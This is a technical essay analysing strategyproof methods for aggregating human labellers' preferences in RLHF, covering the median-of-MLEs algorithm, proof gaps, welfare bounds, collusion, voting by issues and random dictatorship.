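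Labeller 1 can't gain much from such a lie. If the estimate is right, they lose something by being honest only when their weight is below the half-width of 0.1, and the loss equals the weight. The estimate may also be wrong by up to the half-width, so lying can gain them up to 0.2. For example, if the true weight is 0.19 and the estimate is 0.09, the interval runs from −0.01 to 0.19, and labeller 1 loses the full 0.19 by labelling honestly. A labeller with a weight above 0.2 gets the feature at 1 by being honest, as long as the interval contains the true weight.

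Pessimism makes this incentive larger. With pairs one unit apart, 1,600 comparisons give a standard error of about 0.05, so a 95 per cent interval has a half-width of about 0.1. If the algorithm used the estimates alone, as in the earlier example of a noisy median, a labeller with a weight of 0.05 would gain only about 0.016 on average by exaggerating. The pessimistic version almost never gets the sign wrong, but it sets the feature to 0 about 84 per cent of the time, and the same labeller gains about 0.042 on average by exaggerating. Developers who use pessimism to protect welfare when coverage is poor therefore give labellers with weak preferences more reason to overstate them.

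### The bound on the gain from lying

Theorem 4.1 of Kleine Buening and colleagues limits what labeller $i$ can gain. Whatever the other labellers' data are, and whichever parameter labeller $i$ pretends to have, the theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the gain is at most

$$\text{const}\cdot\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \kappa_i=\max_{\pi}\|z_\pi\|_{\Sigma_i^{-1}} .$$

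Here $\kappa_i$ is the uniform coverage coefficient, which is large if labeller $i$'s pairs say little about what some policy would produce.

The case of a single labeller shows where the bound comes from. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that the algorithm learns from honest labels, and $\bar\pi$ the policy it would choose if it knew the true parameter $\theta^*$. No lie can do better than $\bar\pi$. If the confidence set $C$ contains $\theta^*$, then

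$$\langle\theta^*,z_{\hat\pi}\rangle \;\ge\; \min_{\theta\in C}\langle\theta,z_{\hat\pi}\rangle \;\ge\; \min_{\theta\in C}\langle\theta,z_{\bar\pi}\rangle \;\ge\; \langle\theta^*,z_{\bar\pi}\rangle-2f\,\|z_{\bar\pi}\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} .$$

The first step holds because the worst case is no better than the truth. The second holds because $\hat\pi$ has the best worst case of all policies. The third holds because any two parameters in $C$ are at most $2f$ apart, so switching from one to the other changes the value of $\bar\pi$ by at most $2f$ times its coverage coefficient. The labeller therefore loses at most $2f\kappa$ by labelling honestly. In the example with one feature, $\kappa=1$ and $f=0.1$, so the limit is 0.2, as before.

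The theorem allows a probability $\delta$ that the confidence sets do not contain the true parameters, whereas approximate strategyproofness is defined in terms of the expected gain. This difference matters little because, if rewards can vary by at most $R$, the failures add at most $\delta R$ to the expected gain. Setting $\delta=1/n$ reduces that term to $R/n$ and adds only a logarithm of $n$ to the bound.

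### How large the bound is

With ten features, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 0.10 for 1,000 comparisons per labeller and 0.05 for 4,000. With 100 labellers and $\delta = 0.05$, the logarithmic term raises these figures to about 0.13 and 0.07. Recruiting more labellers does not reduce the bound, because each labeller's incentive depends on how precisely the algorithm estimates that labeller's own weights.

The coverage coefficient also depends on the number of features. If every pair differs by one unit of a single feature, and the pairs cover all ten features equally often, each diagonal entry of $\Sigma_i$ is 1/10 and $\kappa_i$ is 10. The product $\kappa_i\sqrt{d/n}$ is then 1.0 for 1,000 comparisons and 0.5 for 4,000. Pairs that differ by two units in every feature, with the signs varied independently, are much more informative, giving $\kappa_i\approx1.6$ and products of about 0.16 and 0.08.

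The constant matters at these sample sizes because it includes the factor $2+e^{LB}+e^{-LB}$ from the error bound for the MLE. If a policy can set ten features to 1, some output has a feature vector of length at least $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$, so $L$ must be at least that large. With $B=1$, the factor is then about 26. Even with the more informative pairs, the bound for 1,000 comparisons is about 4 before any further constants, and no labeller could gain more than 6.3, so the theorem guarantees very little in this case. The true gain may be far smaller, because the factor assumes that labellers judge pairs on which they almost always choose the same way. The theorem is useful mainly for the rate at which the bound falls as the number of comparisons grows.

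### Why every policy needs coverage

Zhu and colleagues prove their welfare bound for a single reward function with a similar chain of inequalities, using the best policy in place of $\bar\pi$, so the data need to cover only that policy. For incentives, the data need to cover the policy the algorithm would choose if it knew labeller $i$'s weights, and that policy depends partly on the other labellers' reports.

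Suppose that in 99 per cent of labeller 1's pairs, one answer has one more unit of both detail and caution than the other, and in the remaining 1 per cent, one answer has one more unit of detail and one less of caution. The coverage coefficient is about 1 for the policy (1, 1), which maximises both features, and 10 for (1, −1). Labeller 1's true weights are (0.3, 0.3), the estimates are exactly right, and $f=0.1$. The data show clearly that labeller 1 wants detail and caution together, but each separate weight is uncertain by about 0.5.

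First suppose labeller 2 reports (3, 3) and labeller 3 reports (−3, −3), so that labeller 1's weights are the medians. The policy (1, 1) has an estimated reward of 0.6 and a pessimism penalty of only 0.1. The algorithm chooses this policy, and labeller 1 gains nothing by lying.

If labeller 2 instead reports (3, −3), two labellers strongly dislike caution, so the algorithm sets caution to −1. Labeller 1 still decides about detail, but the interval for that weight alone runs from about −0.2 to 0.8, so the algorithm sets detail to 0. By claiming a weight of 1 on detail, labeller 1 can raise the detail setting to 1 and gain 0.3. If only the coverage of (1, 1) counted, the gain would be limited to about 0.2, but the relevant policy here is (1, −1), which labeller 1's pairs cover badly.

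Because the other labellers may report anything, Kleine Buening and colleagues use the worst coverage of any policy, a step they describe as arguably coarse. The step loses nothing if, for example, the pairs test each feature separately and every feature ranges from −1 to 1. All corners of the box of possible feature values then have the same coverage coefficient, so the best policy is as hard to cover as any other.

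Both the coefficient and the pessimistic choice also depend on where the features' zero point is set, which is a matter of convention. Suppose a feature ranges from 1 to 3 instead of from −1 to 1. If the interval for its median weight includes zero, the algorithm sets the feature to 1, the lowest possible level, although nothing in the labels favours low levels. The labeller with a weight of 0.05 could then gain 0.1 by exaggerating, twice as much as before, and $\kappa$ would be 3 instead of 1. Zhu and colleagues subtract a reference vector from all the features, and recommend using the most common feature vector in the data. The algorithm of Kleine Buening and colleagues does not subtract a reference vector, so developers would have to centre the features themselves.

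### A gap in the proof

The preprint's proof of Theorem 4.1 has a gap when there are several labellers. It treats each feature separately, which the hyperrectangle assumption justifies for the policies but not for the confidence sets. Those sets are ellipsoids, so the penalty for uncertainty depends on all the features at once, and a labeller can exploit this dependence.

Suppose the algorithm knows that labeller 1's weights are (1, −0.1) and labeller 3's are (−1, −1). It estimates labeller 2's as (0.08, 1), and the confidence set is a circle of radius 0.1. If labeller 1 is honest, the median on feature 1 is labeller 2's uncertain weight, and the median on feature 2 is −0.1. Raising feature 1 from 0 to 1 has an estimated benefit of 0.08 but adds 0.1 to the uncertainty penalty, so the algorithm leaves it at 0. It sets feature 2 to −1, and labeller 1 gets a utility of 0.1.

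Now labeller 1 claims to like feature 2, with a weight of 2. Labeller 2's weights become the medians on both features, and the algorithm sets feature 2 to 1. The penalty is 0.1 times the length of the policy's feature vector, and raising feature 1 to 1 increases that length from 1 to 1.41. This adds 0.04 to the penalty and has an estimated benefit of 0.08, so the algorithm chooses (1, 1). Labeller 1 gets 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, a gain of 0.8 from lying about the direction of a preference.

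More data do not make this gain smaller. If the radius were 0.01 and labeller 2's estimated weight on feature 1 were 0.008, labeller 1 could still gain 0.8, although the theorem's bound would be much lower. The bound therefore cannot hold for all possible data from the other labellers, although the preprint states that it does. The manipulation requires another labeller's estimated weight to be close to zero relative to its uncertainty, and labeller 1 would have to know that. Such cases become rarer as the confidence sets shrink.

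A small change to the algorithm closes the gap by replacing each ellipsoid with the smallest box that contains it. Each labeller then has a separate interval for each feature. The medians also form a box, whose interval for each feature runs from the median of the lower ends to the median of the upper ends, so the algorithm does decide each feature separately.

Take a labeller whose true weight on feature $j$ is positive and lies inside their interval. The upper end is then positive, and a lie cannot improve on that. Honesty can cost them something only if the lower end is zero or below, which means that their weight is at most $2f_j$. In that case the best lie raises the feature from 0 to 1. If all features range from −1 to 1, the total gain is at most

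$$2\sum_{j=1}^d f_j \;=\; 2f\sum_{j=1}^d\sqrt{(\Sigma_i^{-1})_{jj}} \;\le\; 2\sqrt d\,\kappa_i f .$$

This bound is $\sqrt d$ times the one the theorem was meant to give, a factor of about 3.2 for ten features. It still halves when the number of comparisons quadruples. The boxes also make the algorithm easy to run, since it only has to sort the endpoints of the intervals.

### When the other labellers are honest

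Kleine Buening and colleagues remark that if truth-telling only has to be an approximate equilibrium, it is enough for the data to cover the policy that the algorithm learns when everyone labels truthfully, rather than every policy that hostile reports could produce.

Taken literally, that is not enough. In the example of the labeller with a weight of 0.05, honest labels lead to a feature level of 0. That policy has a coverage coefficient of zero, so the bound would also be zero, yet the labeller can gain 0.05. The data must instead cover the policy that the algorithm would choose if the other labellers were honest and it knew this labeller's weights exactly. In the example with detail and caution, the coefficient is 1 if labellers 2 and 3 truly have weights of (3, 3) and (−3, −3). If labeller 2's true weights are (3, −3), the coefficient is 10, even if the others are honest.

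### Tasks with several steps

The algorithm carries over to Markov decision processes with trajectories of $H$ steps. Because a policy now affects which states the system reaches, Kleine Buening and colleagues replace $z_\pi$ with the average of the features over all the steps that the policy takes,

$$z_\pi=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q_\pi}\left[\phi(s,\pi(s))\right],$$

where $q_\pi$ gives the share of time that the policy spends in each state. Assumption 3 requires these averages to fill a hyperrectangle. For a delivery robot whose features are speed and distance from pedestrians, some policy would have to combine any average speed with any average distance, whatever the layout of the streets.

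Theorem 5.1 gives the same bound as Theorem 4.1, with a coefficient $\nu_i$ that measures the worst coverage of these new averages. The proof follows the earlier one, so the gap carries over. Because $z_\pi$ is an average over the steps while a labeller's utility is the sum, the possible gain in total reward is $H$ times as large.

Long trajectories also make the weights harder to estimate. The rewards of the steps add up, so two trajectories can differ so much in total reward that labellers almost always prefer the same one. With $H$ steps, the factor in the error bound becomes $2+e^{HLB}+e^{-HLB}$, which is about 22,000 for $LB=1$ and ten steps. Longer trajectories can differ more in their features, which improves coverage, but only by a factor of up to $H$. Developers could limit the problem by having labellers compare short segments or trajectories of similar quality, for which the worst-case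 factor is far too large.

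## What the median costs and when its guarantees fail

The Pessimistic Median of MLEs follows the median of the labellers' weights, but social welfare depends on their average. Theorem 4.2 of Kleine Buening and colleagues bounds the welfare lost when everyone labels honestly. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi)\le \text{const}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}}+\text{const}\cdot k\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}\;\max_i\|z_{\pi^*}\|_{\Sigma_i^{-1}} .$$

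The first term is the loss from using a median instead of a mean. The second comes from estimating the weights with $n$ comparisons per labeller. Unlike the bound on the gain from lying, it depends on coverage only for the best policy, $\pi^*$.

### How many labels the bound requires

With 20 labellers and ten features, and ignoring constants, logarithms and coverage, the first term is $\sqrt{10/20}$, or about 0.7. The second is $20\sqrt{10/n}$, which falls to 0.1 only when each labeller supplies 400,000 labels. Recruiting more labellers lowers the first term but raises the second.

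| Labellers | First term | Labels per labeller for a second term of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.71 | 400,000 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 10 million |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 1 billion |

These figures are upper bounds, and the real loss may be far smaller. Kleine Buening and colleagues also remark that no RLHF algorithm can guarantee a worst-case loss below the order of $\sqrt{d/n}$, which is 0.1 with ten features and only 1,000 labels per labeller. Their upper bound is larger than this lower bound by a factor of $k$.

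The factor of $k$ comes from a loose step in the proof, which compares the median of the estimates with the true median by correcting one labeller's estimate at a time and adding up the $k$ possible changes. But if every number in a list moves by at most 0.1, the median also moves by at most 0.1, however long the list is. If all labellers judge the same pairs, and these pairs test each feature separately, a factor of $\sqrt d$ can replace the factor of $k$, and the second term becomes $d/\sqrt n$. With ten features and 10,000 labels per labeller, this term is 0.1, whether there are 20 labellers or 1,000.

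Good coverage of the best policy may not be enough if the pairs test features together. In the earlier example, where 99 per cent of the pairs changed detail and caution together, the policy (1, 1) had a coverage coefficient of about 1, but each separate weight was uncertain by about 0.5. Suppose three honest labellers with weights of (0.3, 3), (3, 0.3) and (−1, −1) label such pairs, and the estimates are exactly right. The best policy is (1, 1), with an average reward of 1.53. The median weight on detail comes from labeller 1 and the median weight on caution from labeller 2, so both could be as low as −0.2 at once. The algorithm therefore chooses (0, 0), which gives every labeller a reward of 0. The proof's reasoning implies that uncertainty can lower the median value of (1, 1) by at most 0.3, but here it lowers that value by 1.0.

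Pessimism also fails to use agreement among labellers to reduce uncertainty. Suppose a hundred labellers all have a weight of 0.05 on some feature, and each labeller's interval extends 0.1 to either side. The interval for the median is just as wide and includes 0, so the algorithm leaves the feature at 0. Pooling the labels would make the standard error ten times smaller and show clearly that the weight is positive.

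### When the median stays away from the mean

The first term has a more serious problem, because it relies on a lemma that the median of the labellers' weights approaches their average as the number of labellers grows. Suppose 60 per cent of labellers have a weight of +1 on a feature and 40 per cent have a weight of −2. The average is −0.2 and the median is +1, however many labellers there are. The algorithm sets the feature to 1, for an average reward of −0.2, when setting it to −1 would have given +0.2. The loss stays at 0.4 as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow, although the theorem's bound goes to zero.

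Larger losses are possible. If 51 per cent of labellers have a weight of +0.01 and the rest have −1, the algorithm achieves an average reward of −0.48 instead of +0.48.

The lemma assumes that the weights are independent draws from a sub-Gaussian distribution, so extreme values are roughly as rare as under a normal distribution, or rarer. All bounded weights qualify, including those in both examples. According to the proof, the median can't be far above the mean because few labellers are. This holds for distances that are large compared with the spread of the weights but fails for shorter ones, since 60 per cent of the labellers in the first example are 1.2 above the mean. In general, the population median is only certain to lie within one standard deviation of the mean, and the standard deviation in that example is 1.47.

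Most of the harm from using the median would disappear if the weights on each feature were distributed symmetrically around their mean, because the population's mean and median would then coincide. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2016), in *Truthful Univariate Estimators*, study how to estimate a mean from people who each want the estimate to be close to their own value. They note that for a normal distribution, the median's mean squared error is only about $\pi/2$ times that of the average. The median therefore needs about 57 per cent more people for the same precision.

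The lemma needs a reasonable share of people near the centre as well as a symmetric distribution. Suppose half the population has a weight of 1.1 and the other half −0.9, which is symmetric around a mean of 0.1. In a random sample with an odd number of labellers, the median is equally likely to be either value, so the algorithm chooses the wrong direction about half the time, however large the sample. A weaker condition is enough for welfare, since the policy is right whenever the median and the mean have the same sign on every feature.

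The preprint makes no symmetry assumption. In the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version, Kleine Buening and colleagues still state that the algorithm converges to the optimal policy as the number of labellers and samples increases, and the only condition they name there is policy coverage.

A different strategyproof estimator would not solve the problem. As in the example of answer lengths, developers can add fixed votes before taking the median. For values between 0 and 1 and very many people, Caragiannis and colleagues show that the ordinary median has a worst-case mean squared error of 1/4, while the best truthful estimators achieve 1/16. Spreading the fixed votes evenly over the interval is one way to achieve 1/16. In the 60–40 example, spreading fixed votes evenly from −2 to 2 changes the estimate from 1 to 0.4. That halves the distance to the true average of −0.2 but leaves the sign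 wrong, and under the hyperrectangle assumption only the sign affects the policy.

Fixed votes can therefore only change the size of the majority needed to raise a feature. Requiring a two-thirds majority would give the right answer in the 60–40 example, but the wrong one if the 40 per cent had weights of −1 instead of −2, because the average would be +0.2.

### Labellers who exaggerate

Theorem 4.2 assumes that labellers are honest, but noise and pessimism give them a reason to exaggerate. Proposition 4.3 states the same welfare bound for labellers who follow a weakly dominant strategy, meaning one that serves them at least as well as any other, whatever the other labellers do. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that such a labeller would never reverse the sign of a weight and would at most overstate its size. Overstating the size only protects the sign of the median from estimation errors.

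The proof describes what a weakly dominant strategy would look like but doesn't show that one exists. If a labeller has a positive weight on a single feature, noise may pull the interval back across zero whatever weight they claim. A larger claim makes this less likely, so without a cap no claim is the best one. If the length of the parameter is capped, a labeller may have to choose which of several features to exaggerate, and the best choice depends on which features divide the other labellers evenly. When the algorithm uses ellipsoids, a labeller can also gain by reversing a sign, as in the earlier example where one gained 0.8 by pretending to like a feature.

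Exaggeration can also reduce welfare. Suppose three labellers have weights of 0.05, 1 and −3 on a feature, with intervals that extend 0.1 to either side. If everyone is honest, the interval for the median includes zero, and the algorithm sets the feature to 0. If the first labeller exaggerates, the algorithm sets the feature to 1, and the average reward falls from 0 to −0.65. The median weight is positive here but the average is negative, and protecting the sign of the median helps welfare only if the two signs match.

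### Features that compete with each other

Without the hyperrectangle assumption, a labeller can gain by lying even if the algorithm estimates every reported weight without error. Suppose an answer has limited room for detail and caution, so the absolute values of these two features can add up to at most 1.

| | Detail | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1, honest | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Labeller 2 | 1 | 0 |
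| Labeller 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Median, honest | 1 | 0.8 |
| Labeller 1, misreport | 0.5 | 2 |
| Median with the misreport | 1 | 2 |

The algorithm now puts the whole budget on the feature with the larger median. With honest labels, that feature is detail, and labeller 1 gets a reward of 0.5. With the misreport, it is caution, and they get 0.8. More comparisons cannot reduce this gain of 0.3, because it does not come from estimation error.

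In this case the lie raises average welfare from 1.17 to 1.27, because the honest medians favoured the wrong feature. If labeller 2's weights were (3, 0), labeller 1 could get the same 0.3 by reporting (0.5, 2.5), and average welfare would fall from 1.83 to 1.27.

Developers could prevent this lie by redefining the features. On a graph, the policies that the shared budget allows form a square standing on one corner. If the developers describe each output by the sum and the difference of detail and caution, the sides of the square line up with the axes and the assumption holds. Labeller 1's true weights become 0.65 on the sum and −0.15 on the difference. Both are medians, so honest labelling leads to caution and a reward of 0.8. But this works only if the possible policies form a slanted box. With three features, the same budget produces an octahedron, and no linear change of features turns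 an octahedron into a box.

A single prompt with three responses can also break the assumption. If the responses have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), the policies that mix them fill a triangle, and labeller 1 can gain 0.3 with the same lie as before.

Adding other prompts doesn't help, because with finitely many prompts the averages fill a box only if the responses to each prompt fill a box by themselves (a single point or a line along one axis counts as a flat box). Two responses to one prompt that differ in both detail and caution are enough to violate this condition. Almost any two answers from a language model differ in several ways, so the assumption can hold only approximately. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave restricted sets of policies to future work and give no bound for sets that are nearly a box.

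The usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy also gives labellers an incentive to exaggerate, even with a single feature. Suppose a policy chooses between outputs with +1 and −1 unit of the feature, the starting policy chooses each half the time, and the penalty has strength 1. If the median weight is $\mu$, the optimal policy's average level of the feature is $\tanh(\mu)$, which rises gradually with $\mu$ instead of jumping from −1 to 1. If a labeller with a weight of 0.5, between others with weights of 0 and 3, reports honestly, the level is 0.46. Claiming a weight of 3 raises the level to 0.995 and the labeller's own reward by 0.27. The median algorithm has no such penalty, so developers who added one would lose its incentive guarantee.

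### Large models and nonlinear rewards

With ellipsoids, a direct search for the worst median has to check every combination of which labeller supplies the median on each feature. For 20 labellers and 10 features, there are $20^{10}$ combinations, or about 10 trillion. Replacing the ellipsoids with boxes removes this search but doesn't supply the missing data.

Suppose that a language model has 4,096 features and that each labeller judges 1,000 pairs. At least 3,096 directions then remain untested, and the matrix $\Sigma_i$ has no inverse. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest adding a small multiple of the identity matrix, $\lambda I$. This makes the matrix invertible, but it also adds $\lambda B^2$ inside the square root of the error bound. In an untested direction, the confidence set then extends to either side by an amount of order $B$, the cap on the parameter's length, so we still can't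 tell from the data whether labellers like or dislike a change in that direction. The first term of the welfare bound is also large, because $\sqrt{d/k}$ is about 2 even with 1,000 labellers.

The theorems also assume linear rewards. Adding features can make a reward linear, but the new features may not be independent of the old ones. For example, a labeller who likes medium-length answers needs both length and squared length as features, with length measured from the middle of its range. If a policy's average squared length is 0, all its answers have medium length, so its average length is also 0. The corner of the box where average squared length is 0 and average length is 1 is therefore unachievable.

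When reward models learn their own features, the median of their weights has no clear meaning, because two neural networks can compute exactly the same rewards with different weights. Developers could instead agree on a zero point and take the median of the labellers' rewards for each response. But a labeller can still gain by lying, because this method treats every response as a separate feature and the probabilities of the responses must add up to 1. If the three labellers' rewards for two responses are (0.5, 0.8), (1, 0) and (2, 3), labeller 1 can again switch the choice to the second response by claiming a reward of 2 for it. Kleine Buening and colleagues list nonlinear rewards among the open problems.

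Experiments could show how often these failures matter with real preferences. The preprint contains none, and the abstract of the published version mentions none.

### Collusion and multiple accounts

Strategyproofness concerns one labeller at a time, so it doesn't rule out agreements between labellers. Labellers can trade votes when there are two features, but with a single feature and known weights, a coalition can't benefit all its members, because changing the outcome requires someone to vote against their own preference.

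Suppose each feature can range from −1 to 1. Labeller 1 cares mostly about raising feature 1 and labeller 2 mostly about raising feature 2, but each is in the minority on the feature they care about most. They agree that labeller 1 will report a positive weight on feature 2 and labeller 2 will report a positive weight on feature 1.

| | True weights | Reward if all are honest | Reward after the trade |
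|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1 | (3, −1) | −2 | 2 |
| Labeller 2 | (−1, 3) | −2 | 2 |
| Labeller 3 | (−3, −3) | 6 | −6 |
| Average | | 2/3 | −2/3 |

Honest labels set both features to −1, and the trade sets both to 1. Labellers 1 and 2 gain 4 each, and labeller 3 loses 12. If labeller 3 cared less, with weights of (−1, −1), the same trade would raise average welfare from −2/3 to 2/3.

Such deals are fragile because the median is strategyproof. If labeller 1 keeps the promise but labeller 2 labels honestly, feature 1 stays at −1 and feature 2 rises to 1. Labeller 2 then gets 4 instead of 2, and labeller 1 gets −4. Offline labellers who can't see each other's answers would have to trust each other or find a way to enforce the agreement.

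A labeller who opens multiple accounts can change the result without having to trust anyone else. Suppose 45 labellers want more of a feature and 55 want less. If one of the 45 opens eleven more accounts, the vote becomes 56 to 55. Every account can label according to its owner's true weights, so a guarantee against misreporting doesn't apply. A wider margin requires more accounts. If the split were 10 to 90, one of the 10 would need to open 81 more.

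Each account must also complete its own comparisons, so eleven accounts at 1,000 comparisons each require 11,000 extra labels. However, a person who only wants to push one feature can label quickly or automate the work. The median limits each account's influence, so developers who rely on it also have to check that each account belongs to a different person.

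## Voting on each query and drawing a labeller at random

The median algorithm lets labellers vote on features, so it needs policies that can change one feature without changing the others. Wojtowicz and colleagues let labellers vote on the system's individual choices instead, and the two responses in each choice can differ in any number of features. In their theory, labellers report their reward parameters directly.

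### The impact of a model

In their model, the deployed system faces queries. A query $z$ consists of a prompt and two candidate responses, and $v_z$ lists the features of the first response minus those of the second. A system with parameter $\theta$ chooses the first response with probability $\sigma(\langle\theta,v_z\rangle)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Labeller $i$'s welfare is their expected gain over a system that tosses a coin on every query:

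$$U_i(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_z\left[\langle\theta_i,v_z\rangle\left(\sigma(\langle\theta,v_z\rangle)-\tfrac12\right)\right]=\langle\theta_i,\psi(\theta)\rangle, \qquad \psi(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_z\left[v_z\left(\sigma(\langle\theta,v_z\rangle)-\tfrac12\right)\right].$$

The model's impact is the vector $\psi(\theta)$, which measures how much more of each feature the model produces, on average, than coin tossing would. Each labeller's welfare is linear in this vector, so two models with the same impact give each labeller the same expected reward, even if they answer individual queries differently.

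The possible impacts, including limits, are the vectors $\mathbb{E}_z[t_z v_z]$ with each $t_z$ between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. They form a zonotope, a flat-sided convex shape symmetric around zero. Theorem 1 states that exactly one parameter produces each interior impact, ignoring directions that no query tests. The corners are the impacts of systems that answer every query deterministically. Scaling up a model's parameter can bring its impact arbitrarily close to a corner, but no finite parameter reaches one.

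Suppose the system receives two queries equally often. On query 1, the first response scores 4 points higher on detail. On query 2, the first response scores 4 points higher on both detail and caution. The possible impacts fill a parallelogram with corners at (2, 1), (0, 1), (−2, −1) and (0, −1), so the hyperrectangle assumption fails. The last two columns of this table give each labeller's gain if the system always chooses the first response to a query. Always choosing the second response reverses the sign of the gain.

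| | Weights on detail and caution | Query 1 | Query 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1 | (3, −2) | 3 | 1 |
| Labeller 2 | (−1, 4) | −1 | 3 |
| Labeller 3 | (−1, −1) | −1 | −2 |
| Average | (1/3, 1/3) | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Maximising average welfare means choosing the first response both times. The labellers then get 4, 2 and −3, for an average of 1. But labeller 3 can multiply their weights by 5, which makes both averages negative and raises their own reward from −3 to 3.

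Taking the median of each weight doesn't help here. When everyone reports honestly, the medians are (−1, −1), so the system chooses the second response both times, and labeller 2 gets −2. If labeller 2 claims to like detail and reports (5, 4), the medians become (3, −1), the system chooses the first response both times, and labeller 2 gets 2.

### Strategyproof rules as menus

If the system follows the majority on each query, it chooses the second response to query 1 and the first response to query 2, for an impact of (0, 1). Listing the impacts each labeller could bring about, with the other reports held fixed, shows why nobody can gain by lying.

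Labeller 1 is outvoted on query 1 but has the deciding vote on query 2, so they can get (0, 1), worth −2 to them, or (−2, −1), worth −4. Labeller 3 can decide only query 1, and can get (0, 1), worth −1, or (2, 1), worth −3. Labeller 2 can decide both queries and likes (0, 1) best of all four corners. So (0, 1) is each labeller's favourite from their own menu.

Lemma 2 of Wojtowicz and colleagues states that every strategyproof rule offers each labeller a menu that depends only on the other labellers' reports, and always delivers the labeller's favourite item on it. A lie can then only replace the favourite with something else on the same menu. Conversely, if a rule failed to deliver the favourite, the labeller could get it by submitting a different report. In strategyproof regression, the interval between an agent's two limits is a menu of this kind.

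The lemma leaves open which combinations of menus make one outcome everybody's favourite. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that describing all such rules explicitly is a long-standing open problem, even for lotteries over a short list of options. They also require unanimity, which means that if everybody has the same preference, the system must do what is best according to it. They study two families of rules that satisfy this requirement.

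Developers could use another strategyproof rule, in which they draw one labeller at random, let that person decide whichever of two queries they care about more, and toss a coin for the other. This rule partly reflects how strongly people care, but the second query is left to chance even when everyone agrees on it.

### Voting by issues

The first family generalises the majority vote. Each labeller's report counts only as a vote for one response or the other on each query. The developers may choose a different voting rule for each query, as long as an extra vote for a response never makes it less likely to win and a unanimous vote always wins. For example, they could require a two-thirds majority before the system gives a risky answer, or let only doctors vote on medical queries.

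By Theorem 2, all such rules, which Wojtowicz and colleagues call voting by issues, are strategyproof. A labeller's reward is a sum over queries, and their vote on one query does not affect the others. On each query, voting for the response they prefer is never worse for them than voting otherwise. Reporting honestly means voting this way on every query, so no other report does better.

In the example, majority voting gives the labellers −2, 4 and −1, for an average of 1/3 instead of 1. Labeller 1 cares three times as much about query 1 as either of the others but has only one vote.

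With only one query, no strategyproof rule can avoid this. Everyone who prefers the first response wants it to be as likely as possible, so if claiming a stronger preference made it more likely, they would all do so.

### Why separate decisions escape the impossibility theorem

By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, the only strategyproof voting rules are dictatorships and rules that choose between two options, but the theorem assumes that voters may rank the outcomes in any order. Two queries with two responses each have four possible outcomes, which can be ranked in 24 ways. If a labeller's reward is a sum over the two queries, only eight of these rankings are possible (ignoring ties). For example, a labeller who most wants the first response to both queries must rank the second response to both last.

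The hyperrectangle assumption produces the same structure, with features in place of queries. In both cases, a labeller's preference on one issue doesn't depend on the decision on another, and every combination of decisions is possible. The two approaches coincide if the responses to each query differ in only one feature. The impacts then fill a box, and a majority vote on each query gives the same result as taking the sign of the median weight.

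A single model parameter cannot always reproduce the voted outcome on every query, because there may be far more queries than features. But it can always match or approach the average impact of those outcomes, and welfare depends only on that average impact.

The theorem applies again if a query has three responses that people may rank in any order. But many non-dictatorial rules are strategyproof for separate yes-or-no decisions, as voting theorists have known since the 1990s. Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou (1991), in *Voting by Committees*, consider voters who choose a subset of objects, such as which candidates to admit to a club. Each object has its own list of winning coalitions, and the voters choose the object if one of these coalitions supports it. When preferences are separable, rules of this kind are the only strategyproof ones under which any subset can win. Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti,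 in *Generalized median voter schemes and committees*, extend the idea to issues with more than two positions, using a version of single-peaked preferences.

Separability can fail if labellers care about the system's behaviour as a whole. Suppose a labeller assigns a value of 3 to British spelling in both of two answers, 2 to American spelling in both, and 0 to a mixture. The other labellers have settled on American spelling for the first answer and are evenly divided on the second. If the labeller votes for British spelling both times, the result is a mixture, worth 0, whereas voting for American spelling on the second answer gives a result worth 2. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) points out that quota rules and generalised medians remain well defined when voters may have any preference with a unique favourite, but are no longer strategyproof.

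### Random dictatorship and the single model that replaces it

The second family is random dictatorship. The developers fix each labeller's probability in advance, draw one labeller, and deploy the system that this person likes best. Nobody can gain by lying, because a report matters only if the labeller who gave it is drawn, and then it alone determines which system is deployed. In the example, the three labellers' favourite impacts are (2, 1), (0, 1) and (−2, −1). With equal probabilities, the average impact is (0, 1/3), and the labellers can expect −2/3, 4/3 and −1/3.

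Drawing a new labeller for each query has the same average impact. The system then chooses the first response one third of the time on query 1 and two thirds on query 2, in proportion to the votes. This makes random dictatorship a special case of voting by issues.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can replace the lottery. In the example, its parameter must satisfy

$$\sigma(4\theta_1)=\tfrac13, \qquad \sigma(4\theta_1+4\theta_2)=\tfrac23,$$

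which gives weights of about −0.17 on detail and 0.35 on caution. A model with these weights answers at random with the right probabilities, so the developers need not store a separate model for each labeller.

With more queries than features, a single model usually matches the lottery only on average. Suppose there is one feature, three quarters of labellers want more of it, and the responses differ by one unit on half the queries and two units on the rest. The lottery chooses the response with more of the feature 75 per cent of the time on both kinds of query. A model with a parameter of about 0.67 chooses it 66 per cent of the time on the first kind and 79 per cent on the second. Both produce the same average amount of the feature, so each labeller's expected reward is the same under the model as under the lottery.

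By Theorem 3, a single model can match the target exactly whenever the target lies in the interior of the zonotope. If the target lies on the boundary, as it does when everyone agrees on every query, a single model can get arbitrarily close but can't match it exactly.

### How much welfare the lottery achieves

If no policy gives any labeller a negative reward, drawing one of $k$ labellers with equal probability achieves at least $1/k$ of the best possible welfare. Let $\pi_j$ be labeller $j$'s favourite policy and $\pi^*$ the policy with the highest average reward. Then

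$$\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^k W(\pi_j)=\frac1{k^2}\sum_{j=1}^k\sum_{i=1}^k J_i(\pi_j)\;\ge\;\frac1{k^2}\sum_{j=1}^k J_j(\pi_j)\;\ge\;\frac1{k^2}\sum_{j=1}^k J_j(\pi^*)=\frac{W(\pi^*)}{k}.$$

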